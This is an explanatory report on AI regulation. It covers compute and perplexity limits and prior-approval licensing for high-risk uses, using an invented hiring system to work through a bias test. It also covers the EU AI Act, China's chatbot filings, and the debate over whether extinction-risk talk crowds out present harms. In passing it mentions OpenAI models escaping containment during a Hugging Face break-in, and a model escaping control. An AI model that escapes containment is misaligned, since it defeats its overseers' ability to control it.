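Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it falls when a developer trains more efficiently as well as when the developer uses more computation. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it much better than compute alone for this reason.

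Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but raised three objections to a limit based on this one. He argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage that follows pretraining; that it is easy to game; and that the limit would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where it does not apply.

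Some evidence supports the first objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would be, especially once a limit had made the other methods the only way forward. If Kaplan's third objection is right, companies would then work harder on those methods, and progress would slow by less than half.

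## Prior approval for AI uses that harm people now

Limiting how capable new models may become does not help someone whom an existing hiring system has unfairly rejected. Licensing specific uses of AI might. Lawyers had suggested requiring government approval for high-risk uses well before Altman testified in the Senate, whether or not the underlying model was near the frontier.

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) is an early proposal for prior approval. Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, thought that a federal agency should have to approve certain complex algorithms before anyone could sell them. The developer would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use. The agency could also attach conditions, such as allowing self-driving software only on highways, and could punish anyone who used it elsewhere.

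Tutt expected lawsuits to work badly because the cause of a harm is hard to trace. If a hiring algorithm rejects too many women, the reason may be a programmer's typo, biased training data, discrimination in society that the data reflect, or chance. The software company, the data supplier and the employer can also blame one another. Testing before sale avoids much of this difficulty because the agency only has to check whether the product meets a standard.

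Meeting the standard can still be difficult. Tutt's sample standard for self-driving cars was fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% statistical confidence. To prove that, cars running the software would have to cover about 265 million miles without a fatal accident.

### Unlawful until the developer justifies it

The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale put more emphasis on the burden of proof. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they proposed treating high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer had justified it, beginning with the largest firms' most troubling practices. They gave a fuller account in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023).

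A company would send a written justification to a public authority, which would decide whether to authorise the sale. The company would have to show that its system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose, correctable and lawful. The authority would judge lawfulness mainly by the principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One of these is to use only the data the purpose requires. An employer looking for the best candidate does not need to know anyone's religion or whether she might take maternity leave, so a system that collected such facts could fail even if its predictions were accurate. Outsiders would be able to read the justification, or at least a summary.

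The system would be illegal to sell without a licence. A licensed company could still face audits, renewals and lawsuits.

Licensing AI uses also allows a regulator to treat the same technique differently depending on who uses it and why. Researchers used machine learning to detect slight tremors in the mouse movements of people who had searched Bing extensively for information about Parkinson's disease. Malgieri and Pasquale would let a health provider use this technique for early diagnosis, but would refuse a licence to a company that wanted to use it to discriminate against people likely to fall ill. A regulator could not easily make that distinction by licensing the underlying model.

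Malgieri and Pasquale also argued that a late ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. When Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023, many users had already become attached to it, and some were distressed by the decision. Malgieri and Pasquale thought the authority was right to act, but they argued that a check before launch would have spared it from choosing between leaving a harmful product available and distressing its users.

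Prior approval of this kind has precedents in Europe. Before the GDPR, Italian law required the regulator's approval for processing sensitive data, and French law required authorisation for some automated processing. The GDPR has no such general requirement. Malgieri and Pasquale left two large questions for later work. They did not settle the grounds for refusing a licence, which an authority would need before deciding its first application, or the resources the authority would need.

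### Approving the model, then the use

*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on interviews with 20 experts and proposes one approval stage for general-purpose models and a second for high-risk uses. Existing regulators would run the second stage. An energy regulator, for example, would decide whether a model could help run a power grid, and would have less to check if the model had already passed the first stage. The institute compared this to how the FDA treats off-the-shelf software in medical devices. Such software needs additional approval in severe-risk settings unless the agency has already approved it for that use.

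The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was more doubtful about the first stage. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's methods apply best to finished applications, whose possible harms are easier to identify in advance. The paper takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

AI Now also wanted regulators to ask whether a product works. Debates about AI mostly concern its risks, and often nobody tests the benefits that are supposed to outweigh them. A hiring system that chooses no better than chance has no benefit to justify even a small risk of discrimination.

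Its other useful point is that an AI system's mistakes often hurt someone other than the buyer. An employer may be content with a system that saves money, even if it unfairly rejects some good applicants. Doctors and insurers can turn down a poor drug that the FDA has approved, but job applicants usually have nobody to turn down a poor hiring system on their behalf.

### A hiring system under review

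Suppose that Fenwick, an invented software company, builds a hiring system called Plover on top of Heron, the model from the earlier licensing example. Plover scores job applications and recommends an interview for every applicant above a cut-off. Heron already has its certificate, and Fenwick applies for a licence for Plover under a scheme like Malgieri and Pasquale's.

| What Fenwick must show | Possible evidence |
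|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Applicants know that software is involved and can ask a person to review the result; Plover uses no data irrelevant to the job |
| Accuracy | People with high scores do the job better than people with low scores |
| Non-discrimination | Plover selects men and women, and members of different ethnic groups, at similar rates |
| Security | Outsiders cannot read or alter the applications |
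| Correctability | Fenwick can find an error, fix it and rescore the people it affected |

Accuracy is hard to prove because an employer learns how well people work only by hiring them. Fenwick could test Plover on current employees, but it has no performance records for people earlier recruiters rejected, perhaps unfairly.

To check for discrimination, the authority runs Plover on 1,800 past applications.

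| | Applied | Put forward | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Women | 800 | 180 | 22.5% |

The ratio of the two rates is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75, so Plover fails Tutt's sample standard for hiring software. The standard borrows the four-fifths rule from American guidelines on employee selection. Under the rule as Tutt quoted it, a test generally has an adverse impact on a group if that group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

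The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because with groups this large, a system that treated men and women alike would produce such a wide gap less than once in a thousand tests. But suppose the authority had used only 90 applications, and Plover had put forward 15 of 50 men and 9 of 40 women. The ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce a gap at least that wide about four times in ten. If Plover had put forward one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.83 and it would have passed.

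Tutt dealt with this by requiring 95% confidence that a system did not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. That is hard to show with a small employer's data, because even a system that selected exactly 30% of both groups would need results for about 250 people in each group to pass.

The ratio also doesn't explain the gap. Suppose Fenwick finds that 200 of the women had taken a career break and that Plover put forward only 10 of them, or 5%. It put forward 170 of the other 600 women, or 28%. That is close to the rate for men, hardly any of whom had taken a break. The authority can then ask for evidence that people who have taken career breaks do the job less well. Fenwick has none, so it changes Plover to ignore the breaks and runs the test again. Plover now puts forward 56 of the 200, which raises the rate for all women to 28.25% and the ratio to 0.94.

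Plover now meets the standard, but it could still be a bad product. A system that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 but be useless to the employer. Similar rates for men and women can also hide a very low rate for older women, unless somebody checks that group separately. A low ratio does not always mean that an employer has broken the law, because American law lets employers defend a selection test by showing that the job requires it.

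### How far Europe lets companies assess themselves

The EU AI Act contains the nearest European equivalent to this review. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes its four tiers: prohibited uses, high-risk uses with strict duties, uses that only require transparency, and many other uses with few rules. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, along with uses in education, credit, policing and border control.

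Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Unlike an applicant for a licence, Fenwick itself would assess Plover, which the Act allows for most of the uses on its list. Outside assessors are involved mainly with some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and with products such as medical devices that already need an independent check under other EU laws.

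If Fenwick decides that Plover complies, Fenwick signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that appears on European toys and appliances, and starts selling. Officials can later demand the documents and order Fenwick to correct or withdraw the system. But Fenwick does not need their approval before selling it, so the Act falls short of approval regulation for hiring systems.

A provider may even decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk. Bertolini and colleagues compared the rules for classifying systems to the riddle of the Sphinx. The exemption covers systems that have little influence on a decision, such as software that only sorts applications by language. Systems that profile people don't qualify, so Plover could not use the exemption.

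Malgieri and Pasquale considered the draft Act's conformity assessment a reasonable start but called the overall approach "timid". They wanted the Act to cover more systems, include a general principle of fairness, and let the public see companies' justifications. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, and Colorado has postponed similar ones, so there is little evidence yet of how honestly companies will assess themselves.

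### China's filing system for chatbots

China checks public chatbots before launch. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The company carries out a security assessment and submits it through the local internet regulator. A product that only calls on a model that already has a filing goes through a separate local registration. This resembles the Ada Lovelace Institute's two stages, except that China's second stage does not focus on high-risk uses.

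By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. China thus added 497 filings in ten months. The totals include only services that completed the process, so they cannot be used to work out how many failed.

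A document published by China's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024 indicates what the assessment covers. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that threatens the state or "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, by comparison, has no pass mark.

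Some of these checks deal with present harms, as do older Chinese rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms that require filings and security assessments from services able to influence opinion. The rules also forbid companies from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. But the first group of risks in the 2024 document is largely political, and a regulator that must approve a chatbot's answers can easily use that power for censorship. Malgieri and Pasquale expected free-speech objections to licensing in the United States and compared their scheme to permits for parades. That comparison is more convincing for a hiring system than for a chatbot, because a chatbot's product is text.

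China's filing rules probably would not catch Plover anyway. They cover services for the public, whereas employers would use Plover internally.

### Too many systems and too many settings

A government that reviewed every high-risk use would have far more applications to handle than one that licensed a few frontier models. As a hypothetical example, if companies submitted 5,000 systems a year and each took 200 hours to review, the work would take a million hours, or about 600 full-time reviewers. That number is plausible, since Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had more than 1,000 staff in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Finding reviewers who understand recruitment, medicine, credit and policing as well as AI would be harder than hiring enough people, which is a good reason to give the work to existing regulators.

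A size threshold would reduce the load. Malgieri and Pasquale suggested that duties might begin once a system affects more than a million people. But they recognised that a start-up whose software scores students can do serious harm, so they preferred to give small companies lighter duties rather than exempt them completely.

The setting is a more awkward problem, because the same system can pass in one company and fail in another without any change to its software. Suppose men's and women's scores on Plover both follow a bell curve, but women's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. An employer whose cut-off gives half the men an interview will interview 42% of the women, a ratio of 0.84. A more selective employer that interviews only the top 10% of men will interview 6.9% of the women, and the ratio falls to 0.69. The authority could attach a condition like Tutt's highway restriction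 and allow only certain cut-offs. It would still need results from actual employers, because their applicants will differ from those in the test.

### What discrimination law can do afterwards

Discrimination law still applies when employers and lenders use AI. It can address a particular decision in the setting where it was made, which a review before sale cannot. By Shavell's reasoning, lawsuits also suit this kind of harm because most large employers could afford the damages.

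The weakness of relying on lawsuits is that few applicants are likely to sue. An applicant whom Plover rejects sees only their own rejection, not the 1,800 results that reveal the pattern, and may not know that software was involved. If only one wrongly rejected applicant in 200 finds out and wins, ordinary damages will give the employer little reason to be careful. AI Now found that enforcement relies heavily on journalists and on regulators with too few resources.

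A government could improve those odds without licensing Plover by requiring employers to tell applicants about the software and publish its selection rates. New York City has required roughly this since 2023, along with a yearly independent audit for bias. For hiring, that seems a sensible first step, because it uses real results and costs much less than reviewing every product in advance. The case for prior approval is stronger when a later remedy would do little to repair the harm, as when police arrest the wrong person because of a faulty face match, or a hospital sends a seriously ill patient home because of a software error.

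## The argument that future risks crowd out present harms

Legislatures need time, money and experts both to regulate hiring software and to license frontier models. According to the crowding-out argument, talk of extinction draws these resources away from people whom AI is already harming. The texts that made this argument well known also contain other accusations, some of which could be true even if this one is false.

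### What the critics wrote

On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied to the pause letter, which had cited their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but the four thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They associated the letter with longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to future generations because they may include so many people.

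They wanted a law that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' output. Their complaint about the letter was somewhat exaggerated, since watermarks would help with synthetic media.

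Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a broader attack with the sociologist Alex Hanna in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They began with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that would "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also argued that the technology was much weaker than its makers claimed. They compared chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the toy that answers questions at random, and dismissed a Microsoft paper that claimed to find intelligence in GPT-4.

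The wrongful arrests are as real as before, but the danger from hacking can no longer be called "imaginary" after Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face.

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), two academics who have directed a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risks, replied in *Nature and the Machines*. They report that the editorial ended by calling "fearmongering narratives" about such risks unconstructive. The editors' main complaints were that the doomsday story encouraged countries to race to build AI, which brought companies investment and weakened calls for regulation, and that it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

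On 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Rishi Sunak an open letter. The signatories included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). They described the summit as a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The harms that concerned them included losing a job because of an algorithm and being unfairly profiled for a loan because of a postcode. In the full text, published by Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, the signatories did not dismiss future risks, and wrote that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations" for managing future ones.

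People were still making the complaint in late 2026. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school said that doom was "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats (Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). Gary Marcus said that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" was making the situation worse (Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Marcus had asked the Senate in 2023 for prior review of AI products, which shows that a person can make this complaint and still want strict regulation.

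### Five complaints that need separate answers

The first complaint is that attention and money are limited. A Senate hearing lasts a few hours, and time spent on pathogens can't be spent on credit discrimination. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes another problem, which is that misinformation and privacy hazards look inconsequential beside human annihilation. On this view, even a legislator with plenty of time might neglect biased software because it had come to seem trivial.

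Gebru and colleagues also wrote that talk of powerful digital minds "misattributes agency", when accountability belongs to the builders. For example, saying that OpenAI's models escaped in the Hugging Face break-in, rather than that OpenAI failed to contain its own test, puts the blame on something a court cannot fine. But people who fear catastrophe do not have to describe events that way. A licence puts the duty on the developer, which would make little sense if the model were the responsible party.

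The Bletchley letter is most concerned with who gets to advise ministers. If ministers think the main danger comes from future frontier models, they will invite the people who build them, and a union that knows about dismissals by algorithm will seem less relevant. This could happen even if every forecast of catastrophe were correct. This is probably the most persuasive of the five complaints, because a summit has a limited number of seats and the organisers choose who fills them.

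Another complaint is that frightening claims about AI make the companies' products look more powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) discusses a frightening story about GPT-4 that OpenAI published in the model's system card, a document describing its training and failures. OpenAI left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model. The article suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because such stories are excellent free advertising. Bender told the BBC in 2026 that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)).

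In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in 1953 and decided to answer unwelcome findings by asking for more research. AI companies, he argued, instead flood the debate with possible future risks. If this was a sales strategy, it had become expensive by June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a security concern. A warning can be both good advertising and true, so a company's motive is a reason to check its claims but doesn't show whether they are true.

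The last complaint is that the predictions are too speculative to guide law. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts near-term forecasts but argues that the unknowns grow so quickly over time that planning around longer-term ones is impractical. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay fast.ai published the day after the extinction statement, adds that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argues that the industry leaders who signed the statement should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

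### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote the criticism as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the group was not entirely neutral. The first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects (1a to 1d in the table). The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract from addressing those harms.

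| Premise | Kind of claim | Verdict of Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It increases hype and investment | Empirical | Investment rose, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| 1b. Technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation | Empirical | They are prominent, probably because they were already rich and powerful |
| 1c. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks | Empirical | Limited evidence that they do so consistently |
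| 1d. Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI | Empirical | Recent laws and orders suggest otherwise |
| 2. These effects would distract from present harms | Empirical, with a value judgement inside it | They need not, though some distraction is possible |

Most of these verdicts depend on what caused what. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while worry about extinction was also growing. But ChatGPT may have caused both by attracting investors and alarming researchers. If so, silencing the researchers would not have reduced the investment.

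Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that the tobacco and energy industries also dominated discussions of their products, usually by playing down the risks. They doubted that AI companies would deliberately play up the risks of theirs, because a frightened public tends to demand more regulation immediately.

The reconstruction is clear, but it makes the critics' position easier to defeat than it needs to be. Premise 1 combines four effects and fails if any one of them is missing. A critic could give up the claim about investment and argue only that executives have too much influence. The reconstruction also leaves out the complaint about responsibility. One of its examples for 1d, Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, is weaker evidence now because he signed a law on catastrophic risk a year later.

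Saying that future risks "distract" from present harms is a value judgement, because it implies that people should be attending to the present harms instead. People would call a fire alarm a distraction from a meeting only if it were a false alarm. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, stated the assumption openly in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, where she called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". On this view, people who are already being harmed should be helped first.

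Nobody can settle whether present harms should come first by counting headlines or laws. A person could accept that concern about extinction has taken attention away from discrimination, and think this right because extinction would be so much worse. Another could find no crowding out and still believe that governments owe more to people harmed now.

### From attention to policy

Suppose a newspaper runs 10 articles a month about AI, all on present harms. After a warning about extinction, it runs 40, of which 15 are on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 100% to 37.5%, but the number has risen by half. A critic who cites the share and a defender who cites the number would both be citing accurate figures. The additional AI articles may have replaced articles about sport or property prices, and some readers who came for the extinction story may have stayed to read about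 faulty face recognition.

Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Their reply is fair for a whole society but weaker for a regulator, because one with 20 technical staff cannot assign all of them to both problems. Research can also involve trade-offs. Swoboda and colleagues gave the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about a model escaping control.

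Even when attention does move, policy may not follow. Courts keep hearing discrimination cases after newspapers lose interest, and New York City's audit rule for hiring software applies however much people talk about extinction. Attention can also fail to produce policy, as it did in the six months after the pause letter. To prove crowding out, a critic would have to show that a particular bill, budget or investigation would have gone ahead if people had talked less about catastrophe.

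AI Now found that enforcement relies heavily on journalists, so present harms may still be unusually vulnerable to a loss of attention. If a reporter who would have investigated a hiring system spends the year covering extinction risk instead, fewer people may benefit from the law even if it stays the same.

### The charge of preparing too late

People worried about catastrophe make the opposite accusation, that a government that deals only with visible harms will be unprepared for an irreversible one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compared waiting for clear evidence to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. They pointed out that safety methods may take longer to develop than the dangerous systems do. This partly answers the fast.ai essay, because a danger 15 years away is already urgent if preparing for it takes 20. They also thought that the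 two concerns mostly did not compete.

Price and Connelly gave the accusation a more general basis. They argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals apply this rule when they give heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one patient with a serious heart problem is much worse than wasting a test.

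Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that the seals could fail in cold weather and recommended delaying the launch. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. But the booster engineers had designed the parts they were worried about and had a temperature forecast. AI researchers who predict extinction are describing systems that nobody has built, as Price and Connelly acknowledged.

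This argument rests on expected loss, calculated as in the 30-day review example but in lives instead of dollars. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 240 million lives. The median for forecasters with strong records was 0.38%, or about 30 million lives. If a licence could remove a tenth of the smaller risk, it would save three million lives on average, and few measures against present harms could save as many.

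This version counts only people alive today. Longtermists also count the people who would never be born, which makes the loss vastly larger, and critics direct much of their anger at that step. But the argument doesn't depend on longtermism, because 30 million expected deaths would be enough to make AI a high priority. The probability is crucial. At one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and the licence would save 800 of them.

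### Why critics refuse to multiply

Narayanan and Kapoor set out this reasoning in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and rejected it because they thought nobody could justify any particular probability. Insurers can count past accidents, but there are no past extinctions from AI to count. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory predicts how people will build and govern AI. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement. In the tournament, a fairly high estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times a fairly low one among the forecasters, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

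A forecaster's record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Telling the two apart reliably would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars and still be wildly wrong about the risk of extinction.

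Multiplying a probability by the size of the loss magnifies such errors. When the possible loss is eight billion lives, a guess of 1% seems to justify drastic measures, and so does a much smaller guess if the loss includes everyone who might ever live. Narayanan and Kapoor compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They also argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. A company told not to publish its model could fairly ask where the 1% came from.

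Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, showed why a single probability can hide the most important information. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have evidence for only one star, and as many as four sides could have one, so the chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. The range is that wide because you haven't seen the other three sides.

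Two experts could likewise both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and mean very different things.

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it will not | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Second expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

The second expert reaches 25% by ignoring the last column and dividing 0.1 by 0.1 + 0.3. The first expert thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while the second has almost no evidence either way. Multiplying the second expert's 25% by eight billion would give a precise-looking answer based on practically nothing. Lohn wanted policymakers to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a disaster and how strong it is against one.

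However, not knowing how large a risk is doesn't show that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to choose policies that would be useful even if existential risk from AI turned out to be negligible. In a comment under their essay, one reader replied that the uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked whether policies shouldn't also be useful if the risk turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an event without precedent.

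Price and Connelly's standard has the opposite problem. They suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. Nobody could show that a new technology met such a limit, so a government that took it literally would have to ban almost anything that enough experts feared.

The objection to guesswork also applies more to some dangers than to others. Regulators can base hacking rules on test results rather than on anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. The chance that people will lose control of a future model is still mostly a matter of judgement. If that judgement is wrong, a duty to report incidents does little harm but a long pause could do a lot, so supporters of a pause have more to prove.

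## What has been measured about crowding out

Talk of catastrophe could crowd out present harms in people's minds, in the news, in research and grants, and in legislation. Researchers have good evidence on the first but much less on the others. This gap is a problem for both sides, because the critics of 2023 were mostly worried about what governments would do.

### Three experiments with headlines

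In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

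Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years, or how serious they would be. If crowding out happens in readers' minds, the extinction headlines should lower the ratings for immediate harms.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
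| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(A low *p* means that chance alone would rarely produce so large an effect. The adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses, since somebody who tests dozens will find a few effects by luck.)

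The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. The −0.42 in the second experiment is the one result that fits the crowding-out claim, and it narrowly misses the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42. But the experiments differed. Half the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated one harm of each type, whereas those in the third rated all of them. A small effect in some circumstances is still possible.

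In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally serious. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones.

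Her caution is justified, because participants in the experiments could give every harm a ten, whereas a committee chair planning hearings has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result counts against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also read only five headlines, which cannot reproduce the effect of reading about extinction for three years.

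### Which harms people put first

Polls suggest that most Americans worry about both kinds of harm. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. These options don't quite separate present harms from future ones, since a person could use AI to commit ordinary fraud or to start an epidemic.

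*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll of 2,140 adults from the same month. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce, but respondents did not have to rank the two.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers ordinary harms in more detail. In June and July, 69% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online, and 58% on jobs. The survey had no question about catastrophe, so it cannot show whether people worry more about that or about ordinary harms. In the same survey, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% in the spring, a difference small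 enough to be due to chance.

Campaigns about extinction may even be at a disadvantage in competing for the public's attention. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* describes a test of different messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Ministers may react differently.

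### Support for prior approval and for a pause

Pollsters seldom use the word "licence", but several have asked about something similar. The poll most relevant to present harms, Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had its 1,202 participants read arguments on both sides before answering. The questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) began this part with "immediate concerns about AI programs that are already being used", including wrong information and biased treatment by race or gender.

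Other pollsters asked about AI in general or about the most powerful systems. They include the campaign groups Demand Progress (2025) and Future of Life Institute (2025), the polling firm Verasight in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), and the think tank AI Policy Institute in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Poll | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Should AI that makes important decisions about people have to pass a government test before use? | 79% in favour |
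| Demand Progress, 2025 | Should companies have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them? | 76% yes, 12% no |
| Verasight, 2026 | Should the federal government be able to block a system found to pose a risk? | 80% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Should development pause immediately until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds in favour |
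| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | Which of four options should AI companies follow? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

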